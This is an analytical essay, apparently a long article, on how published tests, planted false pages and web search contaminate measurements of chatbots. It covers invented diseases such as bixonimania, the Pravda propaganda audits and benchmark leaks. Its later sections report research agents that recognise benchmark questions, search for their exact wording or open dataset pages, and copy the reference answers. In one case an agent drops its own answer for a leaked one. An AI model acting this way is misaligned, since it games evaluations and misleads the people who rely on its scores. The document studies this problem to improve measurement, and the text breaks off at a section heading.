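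Less distinctive details can't show that an answer drew on the planted material. Grok was already inventing artisans and rare stones in the first round, before the blog and Reddit posts gave the company artisans of its own, so a later mention of artisans wouldn't show that a model had used those posts. In another answer, a model described a 230% rise in Black Friday sales that, according to Makosiewicz, came from none of his material. Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions in the first round, largely because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. In the second round, Makosiewicz found planted misinformation in 37 to 39% of the answers from Perplexity and Gemini. A count of Perplexity's wrong answers might have shown hardly any change, even though the errors now had a different source.

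Makosiewicz concluded that AI search favours the most detailed story, even if it is false. Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal disputed this later the same month. According to PPC Land's summary of his critique, 49 of the 56 questions were leading. One, about the defect rate of Xarumei's glass paperweights, presupposed both the company and the defects. Montti also objected that the official answers mostly withheld details, while the false sources supplied them. He added that an invented brand has no history or outside recognition to make its own website more trustworthy than a stranger's blog.

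Both rounds used the same questions, so the leading wording that Montti criticizes can't by itself explain why Gemini changed its answer. It may have made the change larger, and it makes the percentages a poor guide to ordinary use. Montti's other two points are more serious because they concern the conclusion about detail. The false stories differed from the official answers in how detailed they were, how readily they gave answers, and where they appeared. To isolate the effect of detail, Makosiewicz would have had to publish two accounts that differed only in detail, ideally for several invented brands.

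### Before-and-after comparisons and unpublished items

A before-and-after comparison with good markers can show that a system took up a particular page, and roughly when. An unpublished item adds little to that. The early answers are also a valuable control because nothing published later can contaminate them once they are recorded. This works only if the team asks its questions before any of the material is online, which Makosiewicz did not do.

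Markers catch only part of the effect, though. A chatbot can become more willing to treat a disease as real without repeating anything distinctive from the page. To measure that change, a team has to know how the answers would have moved anyway, and the earlier answers can't supply this. Suppose the disease team records answers about both of its original diseases before publishing the dalvenosis page, and then again some months later:

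| Disease | Treated as real before | Treated as real after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvenosis (published) | 20% | 60% | +40 points |
| Torvenosis (unpublished) | 20% | 35% | +15 points |

With dalvenosis alone, the team would report an effect of 40 points. But the chatbot also became more accepting of torvenosis, perhaps because the company released a version that is more inclined to play along. If the same drift affected both names, the effect of publication is the difference between the two changes:

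effect = (60 − 20) − (35 − 20) = 25 points

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It assumes that the results for the two diseases would have changed equally if neither page had gone online. Choosing at random which page to publish makes this assumption more plausible, but with only one pair, chance could still distort the result. Perplexity confused Xarumei with Xiaomi, and the platforms apparently misread Muxi Yige. Either error could have ruined a comparison that relied on one name. With dozens of names in each group, such errors should roughly balance out.

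Unpublished items also give the team a control for chatbots released later. If a company releases a new chatbot a year later, the team can't run a "before" round on it, because the dalvenosis page is already on the web. The same is true of bixonimania for every chatbot released since the hoax became public. As long as the torvenosis page remains unpublished, the team can ask any later model about torvenosis on the same day and in the same words as dalvenosis.

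Torvenosis can leak, however, and a rising control rate alone isn't enough to tell whether it has. If a leak rather than drift caused the whole 15-point rise in the table, the true effect of publication would be 40 points instead of 25.

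## What publication of a test does to its controls

A torvenosis leak is most likely to come from the team itself. After the experiment, the researchers write a paper, and a careful paper prints everything another team would need to check it, including the page from the drawer. If the result is striking, newspapers report it. A year later, somebody asks the newest chatbots about the same two diseases to see whether they have improved. By then the web contains a lot of material that wasn't there during the original test, some of which raises the measured effect and some of which lowers it.

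### Four changes and their directions

Publishing the torvenosis page makes it searchable, which changes the control condition. How it changes depends on how much of the paper reaches the chatbot. If a search system passes along only the page, the chatbot receives a normal account of a disease and may treat torvenosis much as it treated dalvenosis. If the system also passes along the sentence saying that the team made the disease up, the chatbot should stop treating it as real.

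Newspapers will mostly write about dalvenosis, since that is the disease the chatbot accepted as real. Their reports lower the acceptance rate in the exposed condition. The control, torvenosis, remains uncontaminated as long as nobody has written about it, but the reports on dalvenosis can spoil the comparison as badly as a contaminated control would. The chatbot may end up accepting dalvenosis less often than torvenosis, which would make it look as if putting a false page on the web had made the chatbot more accurate.

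The reports also describe how the test works. A chatbot trained on them may treat every disease ending in "-venosis" as doubtful, including names that the team has never published. The rate at which it accepts the diseases as real then falls in both conditions, and the difference between them will usually shrink because the rate starts higher in the exposed condition.

Other people may also reuse the names. If someone cites dalvenosis as a real disease, the result in the exposed condition may rise, and the team would credit its blog page with an effect partly caused by another author. Once torvenosis is in print, someone can also cite it as a real disease or use the name for something unrelated, such as a band.

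The table shows each change applied separately to the original experiment. The figures are invented, several of them on the assumption that the change affects every answer.

| Change since the original test | Dalvenosis treated as real | Torvenosis treated as real | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Torvenosis page spreads without the admission | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
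| Torvenosis page spreads with the admission | 60% | 0% | 60 points |
| Newspapers debunk dalvenosis | 0% | 20% | −20 points |
| Chatbot accepts "-venosis" names half as often | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Another author describes dalvenosis as real | 75% | 20% | 55 points |

The measured effect ranges from −20 to 60 points across these rows, although the chatbot has not become better in any of them at judging an unfamiliar page on an unfamiliar subject. Counting markers would give different results, because a chatbot that explains the dalvenosis hoax may well mention the lighthouse keepers. The marker can therefore stay common in answers long after the chatbot has stopped treating the disease as real.

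### Bixonimania after its exposure

Bixonimania, an invented disease, has been both reused and debunked. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reused it in a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. The study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus on 27 November 2024, seven months after the first bixonimania preprint. In a passage that blames screens for dark circles, it calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light. The study's real measurements seemed to fit this claim, since patients with severe dark circles reported an average of 6.6 hours of screen time, against 3.1 hours for the mild cases.

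Osmanovic Thunström thinks this citation made chatbots take the disease more seriously, which is plausible but hard to check. The best-known answers date from April 2024, before the citation, so it can't have caused them. In March 2026 Perplexity was calling bixonimania an emerging disease, which resembles the wording in Cureus, but "emerging" is too common a word to show that the description came from there. Answers from the same chatbots shortly before and after 27 November 2024 would have been much better evidence.

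According to Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*, Cureus retracted the paper only after Nature had contacted the journal, whose editor said that the staff no longer had confidence in the work's accuracy or provenance. The retraction is dated 30 March 2026, and Nature's feature came out on 7 April. On 10 April the preprint server withdrew the second preprint by Izgubljenovic and colleagues, and its page now says that the content was fabricated. Because these three events fell within twelve days, a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects on chatbots.

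Other sources soon repeated the exposé. By 9 April the OECD's database of AI incidents had an entry on the disease, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). The entry's summary, which is labelled as AI-written, calls the disease fictitious. More than five months later, the Slovak television channel ta3 covered the story in *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026). Smithsonian magazine notes that the disease also has a Wikipedia article.

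A chatbot that looks up bixonimania today can therefore find the exposé at the same web address where the team planted the disease, so blocking news sites would not restore the web as it was in 2024. However, one copy of the second preprint's page has no notice of withdrawal and still shows Izgubljenovic and colleagues reporting a trial in which participants received twelve hours of blue light a day.

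Few chatbot answers have been reported with dates since then. In April 2026, reporters at Straight Arrow News described dark circles and sore, itchy eyes to Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, and none mentioned bixonimania. When the reporters asked whether the symptoms could be bixonimania, all three said it was not a real disease.

The answers about symptoms are weak evidence of a change. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she got the name only at the end of a long exchange. If the reporters stopped after describing the symptoms, they might not have seen the name in 2024 either. The direct answers are more informative, but by then they could have come straight from the news.

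About a month after Nature's feature, Anirban Mahapatra, the scientist who wrote the Hindustan Times column, asked ChatGPT about bixonimania with his son. It replied that it didn't recognise the term and suggested it might be a typo, internet slang or a joke. The chatbot probably answered without searching, since a search at that date should have turned up both the hoax and the planted claims, and the answer mentions neither. Mahapatra concludes that the system has "wised up", but if it didn't search, its answer is close to what a clean control would have produced. In that case, the exchange also shows that a story being online is weak evidence that a chatbot's answer was exposed to it.

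### Judgement or prior reading

When a chatbot says that bixonimania is a hoax, it may have assessed the evidence well, or it may have found an article that says so. The reasons it gives don't show which. A careful reader of the preprints would notice that they thank Starfleet Academy and credit funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. But news reports list the same jokes, so a chatbot can now repeat them without having read either preprint.

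The best evidence of judgement is only a single answer, ChatGPT's response that bixonimania was probably made up or fringe. It dates from March 2026, before Nature's feature came out, so the lack of respectable sources is a likelier explanation than press coverage.

To find out more, a team would have to ask today's chatbots about several kinds of disease at once. One would be a new hoax that nobody has exposed, with about as many warning signs as bixonimania. Another would be a real disease so rare that few pages mention it. The explanations then predict different answers:

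| Reason for rejecting bixonimania | New hoax | Rare real disease |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot read the exposé | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| The chatbot judges sources better | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| The chatbot doubts every unfamiliar name | Rejects it | Rejects it |

The new hoax shouldn't be another eye complaint with television jokes in the acknowledgements. A chatbot could reject that because it resembles bixonimania, which would show only that the form of the test had become known. The team also has to make sure the chatbot reads the page about the new hoax, since it can't judge a page it never found. The simplest way is to paste the page into the question. This leaves out the search step and any effect of where the page was published, but it avoids putting another false disease on the web.

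### The Pravda audits

The same difficulty arose in a dispute over real propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of websites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk. On 18 March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard argued that the network was "grooming" AI systems by flooding the web with falsehoods so that they would enter training data or the search results chatbots read.

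Five weeks later, on 22 April, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran their own audit, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three concerned broad claims that reputable media had debunked, and the last five concerned claims so specific that hardly anyone outside the Pravda sites had written about them.

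Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, cited a Pravda site, and nearly all of these came from Copilot. Four of these used the site to support the false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation, but about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, which are topics with little reliable material. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim may get only the Pravda version because nobody else has written about it. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda citations should have appeared across all kinds of questions. But all 34 came from narrow questions, 14 of them NewsGuard's and 20 the team's own.

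This is good evidence that scarcity matters, but it doesn't rule out grooming as NewsGuard described it, since a propagandist can get into search results by filling a void. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does, because its sites copy everything, whether or not Western media have covered it. That argument concerns the intentions behind the network more than its effect on chatbots. The audit also reveals little about training data, since the pages a chatbot cites are ones it found by searching.

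The 33% and 5% figures don't show a decline or prove that one of them is wrong. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard chose obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and that it counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. But NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich has tested some of the same chatbots with similar claims and found failure rates in a similar range to NewsGuard's.

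Even with identical questions and scoring, the chatbots in the second audit would also have searched a different web, because by 22 April NewsGuard's report had been public for five weeks and widely cited. The report had begun to fill the voids it described, so a chatbot searching for one of the claims it covered could now find a page that called the claim false, where in March it might have found only Pravda. Companies could also have corrected the answers the report criticised.

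The April data allow a rough check on this. NewsGuard's five questions had received publicity and the team's five narrow questions had not, and each set produced 160 answers. Pravda citations appeared in 9% of the answers to the publicised questions and 12.5% of the others. We would expect a difference in this direction if publicity reduced such citations, but the gap is only six answers, the claims differ in other ways, and with five questions in each set, one unusual question could account for the gap. For a stronger check, the team would have had to write twenty narrow questions before NewsGuard's report came out, publicise ten at random, and ask all twenty afterwards.

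The audit also lacked a control condition, such as questions about false claims that no website had ever made. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the chatbots weren't simply making things up, because several supported the same false claims. But the questions were built on those claims, so chatbots that tend to go along with a question would also agree with one another.

NewsGuard has been criticized for not releasing all its questions, but releasing questions also creates a problem for later tests. Alyukov and colleagues published theirs in an appendix and a public archive, so anyone can check the work. As a result, five claims once too obscure for a debunking now appear in a peer-reviewed journal as examples of disinformation. The audit has therefore helped to fill the data voids around those claims, which affects anyone who reuses the questions.

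### A test with newer claims

In a joint test in July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard avoided questions that publication had already compromised. They used 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, all of which had appeared since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question, such as whether the event had happened, and a leading one that assumed it had. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, which debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

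One of the leading questions asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled in June. All six chatbots corrected the false premise, and Gemini attributed the claim to "a Russian disinformation campaign". When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT traced the reported number of signatures to Chinese state media. These answers are useful to someone who wants to know what happened, but they have the same weakness as evidence of judgement as the answers about bixonimania, because a chatbot can repeat the word "disinformation" from a fact-check.

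Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington who commented on the results, has seen cases where the only debunking of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and a chatbot found it and used it in its answer to him. A Slovak report on bixonimania could inform an English answer in the same way, so keeping English-language pages free of a test is not enough.

NPR also recorded the first page of results from four ordinary search engines for the same questions, a comparison that earlier audits could have used. These results show roughly what the web offered at the time. NPR counted a search as a failure when the only relevant links repeated the false story uncritically, and a chatbot's answer as a failure when it didn't challenge the story. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, so they were doing more than passing on the top results, though they may just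 have searched more widely. A saved copy of the search results would let a later team see whether the web had changed between two audits, but wouldn't let them undo the change.

Part of the July test is already out of date. NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing's AI summaries had failed on, and those questions no longer produce a summary. Google said that some of its responses had also changed. These products would now score better on the same 30 questions, but the improvement might not extend to questions NPR hadn't shared.

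### The slower route through training

A chatbot with web search can use a debunking in its answer within hours of publication. Search is less likely to reveal the general method of testing with invented diseases. A search for an unpublished name will not normally return an article about a different invented disease, unless the two names are as similar as dalvenosis and torvenosis. A model would probably question invented diseases in general only after learning about them in training. That takes at least months, and the effect then remains when search is off.

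The Fudan University experiments in the spring of 2026 fit this pattern only loosely. Bixonimania was in the news at the time, but AI-search platforms kept citing planted articles about a fuel-tank protocol and an invented snack shop. Models in use that spring had probably not learned about the exposé in training, and a search for the protocol would not have returned the exposé.

How much a leak changes a model depends on what share of the training data the leaked text makes up. In the small models of Schaeffer and colleagues, scores on the mathematics test jumped when the training data contained around 100 copies of the test. The test is about 1.4 million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the largest model learned from roughly 6.9 billion tokens, so one copy was 0.02% of its training text and 100 copies were 2%. A single paper about dalvenosis would be a far smaller share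 of what a commercial model reads.

Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how much probability a model gives to the correct solution, whether or not it can write that solution itself. They used models trained on clean text to estimate the best value that unlimited training could reach. Almost every model trained on text containing a single copy of the test did better than this limit. The limit is extrapolated from small models and may be quite inaccurate, but the result suggests that exposure to a test can measurably affect a model without changing its scores.

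In a control, such an exposure counts towards the leak rate but hardly distorts the result, because the control still answers much as a clean one would. In the small models, later training could also weaken the effect of exposure. When the team trained contaminated models further on a separate set of practice problems from the same benchmark, those that had seen more than ten copies of the test got worse at predicting its solutions, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorised. With 1,000 copies in the training data, raising the randomness of the model's word choice from none to a common setting also cut scores by a factor of up to 40, to about the level of models that had never seen the test.

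The contaminated models also memorised the problems very literally. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or kept the wording but changed the numbers, these models did no better than the clean ones at any dose. A team could not safely rely on this result to rescue a leaked control for a large model by rephrasing its questions, because the models tested were small and could solve almost none of the problems without memorising them.

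Mathematics solutions are also a poor guide to invented diseases because they are longer. A model has to reproduce dozens or hundreds of tokens without error, and the longer solutions were much more fragile. A model can probably learn a fact as short as "piano tuners" or "torvenosis is a hoax" from fewer copies. The copies in the experiment were also identical, whereas each newspaper tells the story in its own words. That variety may help a model answer questions phrased in ways it has never seen.

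Fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about false stories, according to research by Wack and others that NPR reported. This helps users but makes the control harder to preserve. Switching off search protects a bixonimania test from the exposé only if the model's training data end before April 2026, and companies will gradually withdraw models with data that old.

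## Answers found by web search during a test

A model with a search tool can look up a test while taking it, even if the test wasn't in its training data. Research agents, which search and read for many rounds before answering, are the most likely to do this. If the questions and answers are online, a long search has a fair chance of finding them.

Most of the leaks researchers have measured this way are ordinary benchmark contamination and don't involve a control. But as with a leaked control, the error in the score is the leak rate times how much a leak changes the answers. Without these measurements, a team whose torvenosis page had got online would have to guess both numbers.

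### From question to copied answer

A leak of this kind begins with an ordinary web search. The agent enters a query and gets a list of links, each with a short extract. It then opens one or more of the pages, and if one contains the answer, the agent can copy it instead of working it out.

*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) prints extracts from the logs of agents that found answers this way on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that normally take a lot of browsing to answer. In one log, the agent noted that its question probably came from a benchmark and searched Google for the exact wording. The search result showed the answer, so the agent didn't need to open a page. In another, the agent opened a page on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face because it "might contain the answer directly". The page had a field labelled as the reference answer, and the agent used that answer.

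Other agents in the logs got answers from sources besides datasets, including a case study in a research paper, saved records of earlier evaluations, and another agent's published attempt at the same question. One found a GitHub discussion where someone had corrected the spelling of the official answer.

A leaked answer can override the agent's own work. Han and colleagues show a case in which Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research had reached a wrong answer, compared it with the one in an uploaded copy of the benchmark, and switched to the leaked answer. The agent that searched for the exact wording of its question, however, had already found the answer in independent sources, so the leak didn't help it. That question still counts as leaked.

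### Three Perplexity agents

Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published the first measurements in August 2025. That May and June, they had tested three Perplexity agents on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions from over a hundred fields, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions, each of which the team asked four times. The table shows the share of questions for which each agent retrieved a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark.

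| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| GPQA | 2.3% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA both restricted access to their datasets on Hugging Face, but the agents got the data from open copies that other users had uploaded.

The detector counted a question as leaked if the address of any retrieved page contained "huggingface" and a short form of the benchmark's name. For Humanity's Last Exam the short form was "hle", which also occurs in "athlete", so the detector could in principle have flagged a sports dataset by mistake. A more serious problem is that it misses any copy of the benchmark that has an unrelated name or is on another website, and Han and colleagues say that it doesn't capture the full extent of the leaks.

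The team also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The team suspects that those companies' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The lack of links is weak evidence that the agents' results were uncontaminated, since the agents could have found the same questions elsewhere.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro was over 10 percentage points more accurate on leaked questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate. To check whether the leaks were responsible, the team blocked Hugging Face and asked the leaked questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15 points.

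The effect on a whole score is much smaller, because so few questions leaked. On Humanity's Last Exam it is 3.4% of 15 points, or about half a point (roughly 13 of 2,500 questions). Han and colleagues say that a one-point difference can change the ranking on this benchmark, so half a point matters only between models with nearly equal scores. The effect is smaller still on SimpleQA, where two of the agents answered every leaked question correctly, about 7 points above their accuracy on the other questions. Even if leaks caused that entire gap, they added less than 0.1 point to the score.

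These sums cover Hugging Face alone. To look for leaks from the rest of the web, the team ran the benchmarks under five search settings:

| Setting | What the agent could read | Score on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The whole web | Highest |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything except Hugging Face | Modestly below the default |
| Date limit | Pages dated before the benchmark's release | Below the default, but well above no search |
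| Hugging Face only | Nothing except Hugging Face | Well below the date limit |
| No search | Nothing | Far below the default |

Search made the largest difference to Sonar Deep Research, whose score roughly tripled on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled on SimpleQA when search was on. GPQA scores hardly changed, presumably because the models could already answer most of the same questions without search.

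Most of the benefit of search remained under both the block and the date limit, so copied answers can't explain all of it. The drop under the date limit is harder to interpret because pages that appeared after a benchmark's release include copies of it and discussions of its questions, but also ordinary articles that happen to explain an old fact well. Han and colleagues assume that no question requires knowledge from after the release. That may be true, but a newer page could still make the answer easier to find.

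The team also warns that Perplexity's date filter relies on page metadata and may miss pages without it. If undated copies of the answers got through, the date-limited scores were too high and the drop was too small. The drop was too large if legitimate older pages were missing from the results.

### Three kinds of leak on medical questions

A Hugging Face address among an agent's sources doesn't prove that the agent read the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore divide leaks into three kinds, with a separate detector for each:

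- Metadata leakage occurs when the search results include a link to a page associated with a benchmark. The detector compares web addresses with a list of dataset hosts, exam-preparation sites and benchmark names.
- Question-context leakage occurs when the agent opens a page that contains the text of the question, or the passage behind it, without the answer. The detector measures the longest unbroken stretch of text that the page and the question share, as a fraction of the question's length.
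- Explicit-answer leakage occurs when the agent opens a page that gives both the question and its correct answer. The detector is another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with instructions to report a leak only if the page has the question's exact wording paired with the answer.

The team checked only the explicit-answer detector against human judgement. On the first 160 questions of a benchmark called Medbullets, it raised no false alarms and caught 83% of the leaks that people found. The 83% is a rough figure based on at most a dozen leaks, since the detector reported only ten in all of Medbullets. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, about 95% of the detector's alarms were correct, but nobody looked for leaks it had missed.

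The metadata detector is probably much less accurate. Its keywords include "question" and "test", and the latter would match the address of an ordinary page about blood tests.

Wang and colleagues mostly used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, where some of them work. They chose it because they could see every query it made and every page it opened. They gave it 6,803 questions from six benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks are medical, and the sixth is a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The next table covers only explicit-answer leaks. A turn is one round of reasoning and searching, and the middle columns compare the agent's answers at the turn of the leak with those one turn later.

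| Benchmark | Questions with a leaked answer | Correct before | Correct after | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 19% | 79% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 7.7% | 18% | 82% | 2.2 |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 0% | 80% | 2.2 |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 8% | 90% | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 2.0% | 20% | 100% | 8.9 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 8% | 48% | 2.5 |

MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, whose questions circulate widely on revision sites and forums. That probably explains why nearly a quarter of its answers leaked.

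The jump in accuracy from 8% to 90% after a leak greatly overstates what the agent gained. It shows mainly that the agent stopped searching once it had found the answer. Wang and colleagues count a turn as wrong if the agent hasn't yet offered an answer, and in the middle of a search it often hasn't. The agent scored 89% on MedQA with search switched off, so unless the leaked questions were unusually hard, it would have answered most of them correctly in the end.

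In some cases the leak misled the agent at first, because the website listed the answer options in a different order from the test. On Medbullets, the agent was right 80% of the time one turn after a leak, and its final answers to the leaked questions were right about 89% of the time.

The hazard ratio measures how much a leak speeds the agent up. Among questions that the agent hasn't yet got right at a given turn, a ratio of 2.2 means that the chance of reaching the correct answer in that turn is about 2.2 times as high if the answer has already leaked, so a chance of 10% would become roughly 22%. Two of the six ratios are less certain than the other four. The highest, 8.9, is based on only five leaks in three questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 32. The interval for Medbullets runs from 0.99 to 4.86, which just includes 1, the value for no effect.

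A hazard ratio can't be converted into score points, because a leak that lets an agent answer on turn 6 instead of turn 12 raises the ratio without changing the score.

The other two kinds of leak had much less effect. After metadata leakage, accuracy fell on all six benchmarks, and the hazard ratio was below 1 on five of them. The dataset links themselves probably didn't cause the drop, since agents search longest on the questions they find hard, and longer searches turn up more links of every kind. Question-context leakage had mixed effects, but it often led to the answer. On four benchmarks, an agent that had found a question's text was between 2.5 and 6.7 times as likely per turn to go on to find the answer as one that had not.

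Wang and colleagues conclude that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, citing questions from Humanity's Last Exam as the example. That figure seems too high. It matches the gap between the agent's overall score on those questions, 24.8%, and its score on the 77 questions with no metadata leakage, 20.8%. But the detector found explicit answers for only three of the 149 questions. Even if the agent would have got all three wrong without the leaks, its score would have fallen by only 2 points. The rest of the gap comes from questions where a suspicious link appeared in the results but the detector found no leaked answer, and those questions may have been easier than the 77.

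### Sixty leaks and two points

Wang and colleagues also gave the first 100 MedQA questions to three commercial agents. The agents list the pages they visited but not the details of the search, so the team matched the questions against the text of those pages and checked by hand whether the pages also contained the answers.

Gemini Deep Research visited a page with both the question and its answer for 60 of the 100 questions. It scored 99% with search on and 97% with search off, so the leaks could have added very little to its score. If they caused the entire two-point difference, they raised accuracy on the leaked questions by about 3 points on average. A difference of two questions could also be chance.

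The same leak rate would inflate scores much more on a harder test. If an agent could answer 25% of the questions unaided and copied every leaked answer correctly, leaks on 60% of the questions would raise its score to 70%.

Gemini's 60% is far above the 2.7% for Tongyi Deep Research on the full MedQA benchmark. The search engine probably doesn't explain the gap, because Tongyi also received Google results, through a service called Serper. Gemini may open more pages, or the manual check may have caught leaks that the automatic detector would have missed. Either way, a leak rate measured on one agent is a poor guide to another agent's rate, even on the same questions. The result also supports the doubt about the agents in the earlier study that almost never retrieved Hugging Face links, because a detector that looked only for Hugging Face might well have found no leaks in Gemini's searches.

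Step Deep Research, the second commercial agent, had leaks on 9% of the questions and scored 93% with search and 92% without. The third, Valyu, had none. It appears to search selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers, instead of the open web. Wang and colleagues then tried it on 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed abstracts, and found leaks on most of them (the paper says 78% in one place and 65 questions in another). It is debatable whether these were leaks in the same sense, because an agent that finds the abstract has found what PubMedQA normally supplies with the question.

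### Splitting by leak or blocking the source

Evaluators can estimate how much a leak raises an agent's accuracy in two ways. They can compare its accuracy on leaked and unleaked questions, as Wang and colleagues do, or they can block the source of the leak and ask the leaked questions again.

Splitting requires only one run, but it assumes that leaked questions are as hard as the others. Wang and colleagues state this assumption openly, but there are good reasons to doubt it. An agent that finds a question hard will search for longer and is more likely to come across a copy of the test. But a famous question may be easy for the agent and also appear on many websites. Leaked questions may therefore be harder or easier than the rest, which can bias the result in either direction.

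Han and colleagues used both methods and got different results on GPQA. When they split the questions, Sonar Deep Research was no more accurate on the leaked ones than on the rest, but its accuracy on the leaked ones fell when they blocked Hugging Face. This can happen if the leaked questions are harder. Suppose an agent would get 60% of the leaked questions and 75% of the rest right without help. If the leaks add 15 points, it scores 75% on both groups, and the split shows no effect.

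The BrowseComp figures from Pang and colleagues allow the same comparison for five open agents. They first ran each agent on the unrestricted web and counted a question as leaked if the agent visited a benchmark-related page and a language model confirmed that the page closely matched the question. They then ran the agents with filters that blocked dataset pages, GitHub repositories and searches that named the benchmark. They report accuracy on the leaked questions with and without the filters, and the accuracy gap between leaked and unleaked questions can be calculated using their overall scores.

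| Agent | Leak rate | Gap between leaked and unleaked questions | Loss on leaked questions after blocking | Fall in whole score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 6.6 points | 25.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 17.4 points | 4.8 points | 0.1 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 17.5 points | 11.5 points | 0.6 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 22.6 points | 26.9 points | 2.7 points |
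| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 31.8 points | 45.1 points | 5.1 points |

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the effect of a leak estimated by splitting would have been about a quarter of the effect estimated by blocking. For Apodex-mini, it would have been more than three times the blocking estimate. The leaked questions were harder than average for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and easier than average for Apodex-mini, although the benchmark was the same. So a team can't correct for this by checking once whether a benchmark's leaked questions tend to be hard. Some of these differences are also noise. Apodex-mini's loss of 4.8 points is about two questions out of 42.

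The fall in the overall score should roughly equal the leak rate multiplied by the loss on leaked questions. For Agents-A1, 11.2% of 45.1 points is 5.05, close to the reported fall of 5.1. That fall is about ten times the half-point estimate for the Perplexity agents on Humanity's Last Exam, because Agents-A1 found leaked answers about three times as often and lost about three times as many points on the leaked questions.

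Blocking did not change the order of the five agents, but it moved Glasseeker-9B, which Pang and colleagues built themselves, from 1.8 points behind Agents-A1 to 3.3 points ahead. They report no leak rate for Glasseeker-9B and give its score as 61.6% both with and without the filters. Because blocking improved their own agent's position, the team had an interest in finding leaks in its competitors, although it has published the code and the filters for others to check.

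Blocking has weaknesses too. It can overstate the value of the leaks by removing pages that an honest researcher would use, such as the many GitHub pages that don't contain benchmark answers, or understate it by leaving other copies of the test within reach. And because an agent may search differently each time, some answers will change between the two runs by chance. With enough questions those random changes should roughly cancel out, but a difference in difficulty between leaked and unleaked questions remains however many questions there are. Blocking is therefore usually the better method if the team can list the sites that hold the test. For MedMCQA, that list would be long because it would include many revision sites and forums.

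### Rescoring Claude Opus 4.6

A developer that finds leaks after publishing a score has to decide what to do with the affected answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction, dated 6 March, to two BrowseComp scores because of such leaks, a month after the card first appeared.

The higher score came from a set-up in which one copy of the model divides the work among several others. An improved detection system flagged 11 solutions that this set-up had reached in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and ran the 11 questions again. The model got 8 of them right without the leaks, so its score fell by three questions out of 1,266, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

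The new system flagged three more solutions behind the best score by a single copy of the model. Anthropic marked them all as wrong without a rerun, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

Both falls are 0.24 points, but they rest on different assumptions. Marking an answer wrong assumes the model could not have found it honestly. If Anthropic had marked all 11 solutions wrong, the score would have fallen by 0.87 points, to 85.94%. The model answered 8 of the 11 correctly on the rerun, so most of that correction would have been a mistake.

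The rerun is slightly biased as well. All 11 original answers were correct, so a second attempt could only lower the score. If the 11 questions were of average difficulty, a model that gets about 87% of questions right would have missed one or two of them on a rerun even if nothing had leaked. On the other hand, the newer detection system caught leaks that the older one had missed, and it may have missed some too.

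## Why no-search, blocked-site and date-limited controls can leak

Blocking the source of a leak and asking the question again gives a clean answer only if the block works. The same applies to other controls, such as switching search off, hiding recent pages or asking from a new account. Each restriction closes one route to the test but leaves others open.

### Search switched off

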